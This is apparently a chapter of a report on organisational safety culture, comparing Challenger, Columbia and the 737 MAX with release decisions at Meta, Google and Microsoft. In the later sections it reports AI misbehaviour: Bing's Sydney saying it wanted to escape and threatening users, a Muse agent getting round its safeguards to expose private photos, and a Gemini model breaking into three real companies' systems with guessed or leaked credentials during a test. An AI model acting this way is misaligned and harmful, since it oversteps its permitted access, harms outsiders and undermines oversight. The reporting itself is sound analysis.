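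This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only eight units. The true number of errors is also unknown, so we can't tell whether patients were safer on the open wards. But it does give some evidence for an implication of Westrum's types, that a low count of problems may only reflect silence. Together with the nuclear survey, it suggests looking at where reports go. People may report often to a supervisor because they trust her, and turn to a regulator or a newspaper when they don't. If so, an AI company with a steady stream of leaks and no internal memos raising concerns has an unhealthy culture.

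### Bankers and coin tosses

An experiment can partly separate the effect of a company's culture from the effect of the sort of people who join it, which surveys cannot do. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal ran one for *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014). They took 128 employees of a large international bank and made half of them think about their job.

Cohn and colleagues randomly chose half of a group of bank employees to answer questions about their work. The other half answered questions about unrelated topics, such as how much television they watched. All the employees then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which side would win them about $20 a toss. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but an honest group should report wins about half the time. The employees asked about topics like television reported 51.6% wins,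 and those asked about their work reported 58.2%. Similar questions did not make people in other industries, or students, cheat more. The researchers concluded that the bank's business culture had weakened its employees' honesty.

Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and reported no significant increase in cheating (*Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, 2019). Bankers there may have different norms, or the banks that agreed to take part may have been those with little to fear from the results. The first result may also have been partly luck, since the gap was less than one toss in ten per person. At most, the experiments suggest that an employer's culture may change how an otherwise ordinary person behaves, and this is unlikely to be true of bankers in general, let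 alone engineers.

According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test which showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and the run that followed destroyed it.

### Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX

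The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the Challenger disaster. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known study of how an organisation comes to accept a fatal risk. She first suspected that NASA managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to their schedule, but she came to think they had mostly followed the rules.

The space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. The designers expected no damage to these rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated and classed the erosion as an acceptable risk, because they calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and because there was a second ring behind it. Erosion happened again on later flights, sometimes worse.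 Each time, they analysed it, found it within the limits of what they had already accepted, and approved the next launch. In January 1985, after unusually cold nights in Florida, gas got past a first ring in the worst case so far, but the shuttle again returned safely.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference not to launch with the booster's O-rings below 53°F, their temperature on a flight a year earlier when gas had leaked past them. NASA managers challenged the argument, pointing out that gas had also leaked on a warm day and that nobody had proposed such a limit before. One asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's people left the call for about half an hour to confer. Two engineers kept objecting until a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on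 his management hat. The four managers in the room then voted to launch, without asking the engineers to vote. When the call resumed, NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

Vaughan called the long lead-up the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has yet followed from it. This is a dangerous case of what Schein described, in which repeated success turns an opinion into an assumption. The engineers who protested that night had helped approve the earlier flights, which made a sudden objection harder to defend. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives more weight to pressure at the contractor and at NASA, which kept the warnings from being decisive. The two accounts are compatible, since years of accepted damage explain why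 the objection sounded weak, and the schedule explains why managers were unwilling to listen to it.

Seventeen years later, in 2003, insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. Foam had come off on most of the earlier flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to treat it as something to repair between missions. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing in orbit, and managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA's organisational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam", and devoted a chapter to the parallels with Challenger. Once again, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA's own principles required proof that it was safe. NASA had reorganised its safety offices after 1986, but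 by 2003 schedule and budget pressure had returned, and the safety staff again depended on the programmes they were supposed to check.

Boeing's case involves more concealment. In 2020 the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published a report on the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed within five months and killed 346 people. Along with new engines, Boeing had added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and it left the software out of the pilots' manuals. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf reported undue pressure. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing also argued to regulators that the system had already performed well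 on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

Like most reconstructions of AI launches, these accounts start from a failure. In hindsight, almost any fault that engineers chose to tolerate can look like the normalisation of deviance. Using the idea before an accident would require asking people what result would make them stop, writing down their answer, and checking whether they quietly change it when that result arrives.

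### Doubts about culture as an explanation

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually fail, however conscientious their staff are. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each event triggers the next before anyone can step in. Perrow warned that an extra safety device may only add one more part that can interact with the rest. For the worst cases, including nuclear power, he recommended abandoning the technology.

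Dobbe cites a related lesson from the engineer Nancy Leveson, that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. Other researchers point to organisations that run hazardous technology for long periods with few accidents by taking every small anomaly seriously. *Unsafe at any AUC* takes Leveson's position between the two camps, that added controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system, but that removing the hazard through redesign is better. Perrow's argument does not fit Challenger very well, because the night before the launch the engineers identified the part that would fail and explained why. It may fit AI agents better when many of them act at once on the open internet, faster than anyone can read their logs.

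In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), Susan Silbey criticised managers and engineers for talking about safety culture as a set of shared attitudes that a company can adjust, because this draws attention to whether workers care enough and away from who has the authority to stop production and who profits if nobody does. The Thiokol teleconference supports her argument. The engineers cared, and said so for most of the evening to people well above them, but they had no vote in the decision.

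*Unsafe at any AUC*, one of whose four authors works at Google Research, quotes Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system to be installed, and applies it to the AI industry's liking for checklists, audits and appointed critics. In experiments on teams, for example, a colleague has little effect when everybody knows they are playing devil's advocate. A real critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Even then, according to the paper, the result depends on whether the company has agreed beforehand that a certain kind of concern will be decisive, so that staff do not have to argue the point again before every launch.

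Silbey's objection is probably the stronger one against the simple claim that outcomes depend on culture. But culture still matters, because a vote does little for an engineer who has learned never to use it, as Boeing's certifying employees may have felt. The claim still holds if "culture" includes who gets to decide.

### What carries over to AI companies

The injury figures do not carry over to AI companies. A steelworker who answers a safety survey could be injured himself, so he has good reason to notice when management stops caring about safety. At an AI company, the person harmed may be a thirteen-year-old with an eating disorder, and the employee who tested the system may never find out what happened to her. Staff who feel none of the harm could sincerely give their employer high marks.

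Researchers could not repeat the nuclear study on AI companies at present. Morrow and colleagues had 63 sites that answered the same questions and reported to the same regulator. With six companies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so auditors of AI companies will have to rely on close study of each one. Survey results would also become outdated quickly in a company that doubles in size every year.

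Normalisation of deviance applies to AI developers too, but it can be harder to detect. Thiokol's engineers began with a clear standard, that the rings should not be damaged, so one can trace how they moved away from it. AI developers often have no settled standard for what a chatbot should do in the two-hundredth message of a conversation. If they decide what is tolerable after seeing the test results, nobody can trace the drift, because there is no earlier standard to compare against. The thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks could provide one, as long as the companies don't change them when a model comes close to reaching them.

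A chatbot has an advantage over a shuttle because its maker can usually withdraw it. This makes learning from mistakes far more defensible for an ordinary chatbot than for a rocket. It also weakens the case David Robinson has made since leaving OpenAI for copying the nuclear industry wholesale. The ability to withdraw a model helps much less if the model can break into other people's computers during a test, before its release.

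Nuclear operators also answer to a regulator that can order a plant to shut down. However, Lochbaum (2014) complained in *NRC and Safety Culture* that the NRC's 2011 policy statement encourages plant owners to maintain a good safety culture but does not require it.

The most usable precedent may come from the technology industry. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how engineers at Google and elsewhere keep large online services running with an "error budget", an agreed allowance of failure. If a service exceeds it, new features are delayed. Executives can often overrule the engineers, but doing so is made difficult on purpose, and they have to account for it afterwards. An AI company could treat the tester's memo the same way by deciding before the tests how many harmful answers in long conversations would delay a launch. But harms such as a teenager learning to hide an illness are harder to count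 than outages, and they don't cost the company money within minutes as outages do.

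## Facebook and Meta, from a memoir of carelessness to rules for chatbots

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and became its director of global public policy. She travelled with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and dealt daily with his deputies. Her memoir *Careless People* is the fullest insider argument that harm comes from carelessness. In a passage that the Institute for New Economic Thinking quotes, she compares the company's leaders to "fourteen-year-olds who've been given superpowers" and more money than they could sensibly handle.

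"Careless" can cover both honest error and indifference. Wynn-Williams's account of Myanmar is mostly about indifference.

### Who knew what about Myanmar

In 2013 Myanmar's rulers blocked Facebook, and the company sent Wynn-Williams to get access restored. According to Current Affairs' *The “Careless People” Who Make Up Elite Institutions*, a critical essay on the book, officials told her that people were using false posts to set Buddhists and Muslims against each other. Facebook had some reason to discount this, because dictatorships often justify censorship that way. She persuaded the officials to lift the block. The next year a post with a fabricated story of a rape led Buddhist mobs to attack Muslims, and for hours Facebook's moderators refused to take it down.

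The later warnings were harder to dismiss. *The Thing About Facebook*, Paul Barrett's 2025 review of the memoir, recounts that by 2015 civil society groups had written to the company and its own security team had documented some of the abuse. When Wynn-Williams's team asked the content operations team to remove dangerous posts, it often replied that the posts broke no local law. In February 2017 she tried and failed to hire someone to oversee Myanmar. That August the army began a campaign that drove some 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. UN investigators concluded that Facebook had played a "determining role" in spreading the hatred behind it.

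Wynn-Williams names Zuckerberg and three of his senior executives as people who understood the danger and ignored it. She thinks they ignored it because they didn't care, not because they bore Muslims any ill will or were short of money.

Managers at Facebook's headquarters gave Barrett a different explanation in 2019, saying they should have paid attention much sooner but hadn't understood what was happening in a faraway country. But 404 Media's *'Careless People' Is the Book About Facebook I've Wanted for a Decade* recounts its writer's 2018 interview with Guy Rosen, then head of product, who said the company's moderation software could not process Burmese because of the way people there encoded text. Facebook also had very few moderators who knew the language and none in the country, seven years after it had started operating there. The company would have known that it couldn't read its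 users' posts, even if it didn't know what they said.

### Meta's denial and the critics' doubts

Meta, as Facebook renamed itself in 2021, calls the book "false and defamatory". In March 2025 it began an emergency arbitration and won a ruling that Wynn-Williams should stop promoting the book. A spokesman presented the ruling as proof that the book should never have been published. But the case was about her severance agreement, which Meta said barred her from disparaging the company. Such an agreement can cover true statements as well as false ones, so the ruling is little help in judging who is right. The publisher said it was not bound by the arbitration and kept selling the book.

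Wynn-Williams has her own reasons to think badly of Meta, which fired her after she accused her boss, Joel Kaplan, of sexual harassment. Kaplan denied the accusation, and the company cleared him. Her book also has no source notes. Barrett still finds her unusually credible because she saw Meta's leaders up close and kept emails and slide decks.

Current Affairs says she shares the responsibility. She ran much of the overseas expansion she condemns, and she stayed for another year and a half after deciding she could not change the company, partly for health insurance and partly for shares worth millions. She also dates the Rohingya catastrophe to August 2017, although more than 80,000 people had fled in October 2016, before her failed attempt to hire someone. She admits she was part of a "lethal carelessness". Her own role gives her a motive to blame people above her, though it does not make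 her account false.

The essay also disputes her title, arguing that Zuckerberg "is not careless" because he cares obsessively about his own wealth and power. This fits her account of Facebook deliberately selling ads based on teenagers' moods better than it fits Myanmar. In April 2017 a leaked document showed Facebook offering advertisers the chance to reach 13- to 17-year-olds when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". By her account, a privacy team confirmed internally that the company sold such targeting, and senior executives approved a public denial anyway. An advertising executive complained to her that the denial made a service that "puts money in all our pockets" look nefarious.

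Greed also explains the rush for new users in Myanmar, but it doesn't as easily explain why a rich company had almost no one who could read Burmese. The two explanations are compatible, because people who care intensely about growth may give little weight to anyone who doesn't affect it. The disagreement matters more for whether the company's leaders could have acted differently. After Babel's *What Careless People Teaches Us About the Tech Lobby’s Playbook* quotes Wynn-Williams's conclusion that they "really could have chosen to do it all differently". That would be untrue if the market had left them no choice, as Chiang's argument implies.

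### The rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters described a document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a bot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and could comment on a child's attractiveness. One sample answer was for an eight-year-old. The rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They included the caveat that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

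The document listed its approvers, who included legal, public policy and engineering staff and Meta's chief ethicist. They had given some thought to what a bot might say. For users who wanted a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, for example, the rules suggested one of her holding an enormous fish. Yet the passages on children stayed in the document even though the chief ethicist had approved it. Each department may have assumed another had checked those passages, which would make this a case of divided responsibility.

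Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and conceded that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta left in other passages that Reuters had questioned, including one that let the bot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It declined to release the new version. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance.

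Meta had earlier chances to find the problem. In April 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with minors. In a letter dated 27 May, state officials asked whether Meta had removed safeguards to allow such role-play (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). The Office of Senator Markey complained in another letter that Meta had left the rules unchanged until Reuters exposed them. Deleting the passages would have taken an afternoon. The people who handled the press and the attorneys general may not have known what was in the standards, but somebody should have checked after those two warnings.

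### What safety staff told Zuckerberg's company

Emails and messages dating back to early 2024, which New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit, became public in January 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the documents indicate that Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to AI companions, chatbots that play a character, although safety staff warned that these were capable of sexual interactions.

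The Western Journal, a partisan conservative site, quotes two of the objections. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to market a product that created under-age romantic companions for adults. Antigone Davis, global head of safety, wanted to stop adults from creating such companions. These are real counterparts of the tester's memo from much more senior people.

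Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. One employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard" for parents to be able to turn the chatbots off, but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". The Western Journal also quotes a summary of a February 2024 meeting in which Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to frame the subject around "choice and non-censorship". A belief in choice might justify letting adults talk to whatever characters they like, but it less clearly justifies refusing parents a way to turn the chatbots off.

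Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture", and he did choose them to win a case. The quotations are also all secondhand reports of what Zuckerberg wanted, and a manager who is losing an argument may be tempted to invoke the boss. Meta's later conduct makes the messages somewhat easier to believe. It announced new tools for parents in October 2025, and in January 2026, shortly before the documents became public, it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until the tools were ready.

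Meta also had internal test results. Damon McCoy, a professor and expert witness for New Mexico, cited tests in which the chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time (as summarised in NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*). The 67% figure was the worst result, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary teenager would have encountered violations.

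By the end of April 2026, New Mexico had won a jury verdict that Meta violated consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The state had sued in December 2023 over adults harassing minors, so the verdict is weak evidence about chatbots. The state then sought remedies including a child safety monitor, paid for by Meta, who could take confidential reports from employees and publish findings (Fortune, 2026). Meta replied that the state was ignoring the hundreds of other apps teenagers use. Confidential reporting helps when managers suppress warnings, but the warnings here seem to have already reached Meta's leaders, so the monitor's power to publish might matter more.

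### The $17 billion settlement

In a separate federal case, about social media rather than AI, states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, hiding the risks and collecting data from under-13s. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later the two sides announced that Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle the claims of 47 states. The deal ended the trial before Zuckerberg could testify. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) notes that Meta has denied the allegations.

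The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either restriction. Meta would hide "like" counts from them, offer them a feed not personalised by an algorithm, and give access to an independent auditor. None of the listed terms mentions chatbots. The deal still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it, and it left parents and school districts free to pursue their own claims.

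The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion. If the company pays in equal instalments, each will equal about three days of that revenue. This is roughly the situation Kovarik described, in which a company's losses can be much smaller than the harm it may have done.

About 30% of the money is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures and together pay as much. The daily limit also falls to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms. These conditions suggest that Meta feared losing teenagers to its rivals. They are the best sign of competitive pressure in its case, although any company negotiating a penalty has reason to bring up its rivals.

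### The delay of Muse

Meta has also delayed a product. Muse is an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, and can send emails, book travel and sell a car for its user. Katie Paul, who covered the launch for Reuters on 8 September 2026, reported that Meta had put off the release in April to make the agent more secure. Vishal Shah, a vice president, told her that the extra work had enabled it to "hit the minimum bar". A second agent now monitors what Muse plans to do and sometimes makes it ask permission.

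A week later, Zuckerberg cited the delay as proof that a company can slow down on its own. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he argues that legal liability and the wish to keep customers already push companies towards safety. In his full post, which ETV Bharat also printed, he adds that Meta "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". But three weeks earlier, Meta had made part of its child-safety settlement depend on what its rivals did.

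The delay is evidence against the idea that Meta releases everything as fast as it can. Meta held back a product central to Zuckerberg's plans for about five months, in a year when it expected to spend more than $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure. But an agent that leaks customers' emails or payments drives them away at once, so Meta also had a commercial reason to delay. It may have less commercial reason to hold back a chatbot that flirts with a fourteen-year-old, because the flirting could keep her using the app for longer.

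The launch itself was less reassuring, because employees testing Muse that week reported serious flaws on internal message boards. In one case, the agent was asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its safeguards and exposed someone's private photos. Meta did not comment on the reports. It is a good sign that staff could post them where colleagues, including the chief technology officer, were posting their own complaints. Meta launched anyway, and outsiders cannot tell whether it had judged these flaws tolerable or had not yet dealt with them.

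### Why indifference fits best

The chatbot documents fit indifference better than the other three explanations. Nothing in them suggests that anybody wanted to hurt children, and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed explicit conversations. Honest error, Meta's own explanation, could account for bad examples in a very long rulebook, but not for the refusal of parental controls after safety staff had argued for them. Pressure is harder to rule out, because an attorney general has no reason to publish messages in which executives worry about rivals. Still, Meta was later able to delay Muse for months and take AI characters away from teenagers altogether.

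For Myanmar the verdict is less secure, since it depends heavily on Wynn-Williams, but Rosen's admission about Burmese supports it.

The filings also support Silbey's complaint that talk of culture distracts from who has authority. Meta's safety staff objected early and in writing, so teaching them to speak up would have changed little. Like Thiokol's engineers on the night before the Challenger launch, they lacked the power to refuse. If the rest of the correspondence shows that Zuckerberg considered and answered the objections, Meta could weaken this reading by releasing it.

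## Microsoft and Google after ChatGPT

The effect of competitive pressure is hard to judge at Meta because nobody has seen the company without it. At Google and Microsoft, we can roughly compare behaviour before and after the pressure increased. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, a start-up working with Microsoft, released the chatbot ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by the following spring. The pressure on both companies rose within weeks, while their leaders, published principles and most of their staff stayed the same. If culture had been the reason they held back risky chatbots, they should have continued to hold them back, at least for a while.

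### The chatbots Google held back

Google had done much of the research behind ChatGPT and already had chatbots of its own. It announced one, Meena, in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three sources in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, reprinted from an April 2023 *New York Times* investigation. Google announced a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but before ChatGPT the public could try it only in a limited demonstration app. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, cites a former employee who said that even Google's own engineers could find it hard to access its most advanced models.

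Google had reasons to fear embarrassment. In 2015 its Photos service labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". Three years later it said it had blocked the search term but had not fixed the underlying AI. Microsoft had a similar experience in 2016, when it withdrew its chatbot Tay after users prodded it into racist replies.

Google also held back criticism of chatbots. In late 2020 it stopped Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, from publishing a paper warning that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory text. Google had pushed both out by February 2021, accusing Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account. In January 2022 it refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a paper on the privacy risks of large models. Withholding Meena protected Google's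 reputation, as blocking these papers did, so it is weaker evidence of a safety culture than it appears.

### How Bard got past its reviewers

In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red". They also proposed a "green lane", a shorter process for assessing and reducing possible harms, according to a report relayed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met with the executives who review advanced technology and told them to fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, head of the group that checked products against Google's AI principles, attended the meeting and later described it to her staff. In a recording, she summed up Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

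Google scores products on their readiness for release, and that month Gennai told her group that the company might have to lower some standards. Child safety would still need 100%, but 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. NASA's engineers had widened their limits after each shuttle that came back safely, while Google was lowering a standard because a rival had launched a product. That launch was little evidence about whether Bard's biases would hurt anyone.

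Before launching Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, Google asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Others reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would cause a crash, and that its scuba diving tips could kill. In February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it, in a note that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. Gennai changed their evaluation, and on 21 March Google opened Bard to some users as an "experiment".

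The staff messages and the recording of Gennai are well documented, since Bloomberg saw screenshots of the messages and the *Times* reviewed the recording. How Gennai changed the evaluation is less certain. Two anonymous people told the *Times* that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks, and that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Her explanation comes close to confirming that she removed the recommendation. If Google published both versions, readers could see whether she also softened the rest.

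If she did remove it, the leaders who approved Bard may have received a list of dangers without the two reviewers' verdict. Neither newspaper reported that anyone punished the reviewers, but they no longer had a say once Google had classed Bard as an experiment. Warnings get lost this way in companies that Westrum called bureaucratic.

Google responded that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates. Some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots, and Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, saw "positive changes" from the code red. Ethics staff told Bloomberg that the company had ordered them not to get in the way and that speaking up had become futile, but people who talk to reporters about their employer are more likely to be unhappy with it. The reviewers may also have been too cautious, as no plane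 crash is known to have resulted from Bard's advice.

### Microsoft started earlier

Much of what Microsoft did came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot explain all of it. About ten months before Bard's launch, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking. That summer, chief executive Satya Nadella decided that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October, Microsoft moved most members of Ethics and Society, one of its largest technology ethics teams, to other groups.

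Microsoft seems to have been chasing an opportunity more than responding to a threat. Its search engine, Bing, was a distant second to Google's (Mollman, 2023), so Microsoft had a lot to gain from a chatbot that drew people away from Google and less to lose if the chatbot misbehaved. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive, wrote to colleagues that worrying now about problems they could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". He thought the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes with a head start of only weeks. Nothing in the published lines of his email suggests that he would have preferred to wait if others had.

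Microsoft had added the chatbot to Bing for a limited set of users on 7 February. Fortune (2023) described an exchange in which the chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it was called Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married. It insulted and threatened other users. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns, and Business Today (2023) reported that it took months of work before people could have longer ones without such responses.

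The few people left in Ethics and Society had been joining the Bing team's daily meetings. In December an executive assured them by email that their work remained vital. After the launch they recorded concerns that users might depend on the chatbot too much or mistake it for a human, and in mid-March Microsoft laid them off. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, responded that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Moving ethicists into product groups can bring them closer to the decisions, so closing one team does not prove that Microsoft cared less about ethics. Five current and former employees made a more telling complaint, that the company did not consistently enforce its AI guidelines.

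### The test in India

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that Microsoft had tested Sydney in India in November 2022, months before Roose used it, and that people there had already complained of similar behaviour. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reported that Microsoft had apparently tested it in Indonesia too. As Semafor pointed out, Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian test, although transparency is one of its AI principles.

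Microsoft introduced the five-turn limit within weeks of the launch and could have included it from the start, which makes these complaints more awkward for the company. But a complaint on a support forum may never reach the people who decide on a launch, so they may have ignored the warning or never seen it.

A more serious allegation is that Microsoft skipped a safety check. It had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to review powerful models before release. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that the Indian test used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and bypassed the board. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test (as relayed in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*). The reporters conducted more than 100 interviews and had internal documents, including memos by two people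 who had fallen out with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The forum posts cannot confirm the claim about the board because a complaint about Sydney does not establish which model was behind it. Older posts indicate that Microsoft had been testing a bot called Sydney for years, according to Business Today's *Microsoft's Bing AI chatbot 'Sydney' was secretly tested in India for years* (2023). The claim therefore depends on insiders. It also became part of the case against Altman at OpenAI, whose lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central.

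Microsoft (2023) gave a more flattering account in its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, saying that the two companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for several models, including GPT-4. Both accounts could be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the wider launch. If the allegation is right, it is more damaging than the Bard story, because Google hurriedly changed its rules for reviewers, whereas Microsoft would have ignored a check it had designed long before the race began.

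*The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing. OpenAI may have been right about the danger, but it had a commercial reason to want Bing delayed because its own chatbot competed with it.

### Google's late safety reports

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without the safety report that normally accompanies a new model. Critics said this broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Google later published a short model card, which an AI governance expert called meagre and worrying. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that a more complete report would come "once per model family".

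Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, put off the technical report until the series was generally available. Google published the report in June, when people had been using the model for more than two months. The label "preview" worked much as "experiment" had for Bard, in that the public could use the product while Google treated its usual duties as not yet due.

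Google was not the least open developer about safety testing. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had published about their tests for dangerous abilities. On biological and chemical weapons, it found a high level of detail from Anthropic and a moderate level from Google, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported nothing. Google's timing also improved when it published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November, the same month it released the model.

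### Gemini 4 Argon and the three break-ins

On 30 September 2026 Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it. It also voluntarily gave the US government early access (Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). This time the full report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), came out in October, within about a month of the restricted release. It includes tests by outsiders.

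Google gave up a good deal of early business by doing this, but it had less reason to fear that customers would go elsewhere because Anthropic had already limited its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small number of trusted organisations. A model that helps criminals break into hospital computer systems would also do Google more damage than a chatbot that gives bad advice about scuba diving.

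Less than two weeks earlier, Google had confirmed that a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during tests run by the security firm Irregular. In one case, the task involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and the model guessed a password to the real company's service. In the other two, it found login details in public online repositories and used them. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model stopped in all three cases and Google had made sure the companies knew. A spokesperson said Google had also notified the authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

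Irregular had told the AI developers about the problem in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins publicly only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them in September. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a poor reason, because although it is better for a model to stop after guessing a stranger's password than to carry on, the checks had not kept it out. Staff on the more open hospital wards in Edmondson's study would probably have reported this as a near miss.

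### A lifelong ban on criticism

In August 2026, Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and into global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported fears that the team would lose access and independence.

A larger dispute concerned a deal that lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks. This is also a release decision, but an unusual one because Google can see little of what happens to the models afterwards. About 600 employees had petitioned against such work in April. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in June, wrote that Google signed the deal after senior management had insisted it would not (Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*). Two more researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, had resigned over military work by late October.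 Google replied that it checks such contracts against its AI principles and that employees can raise concerns without retaliation. It had earlier said that its military agreements restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

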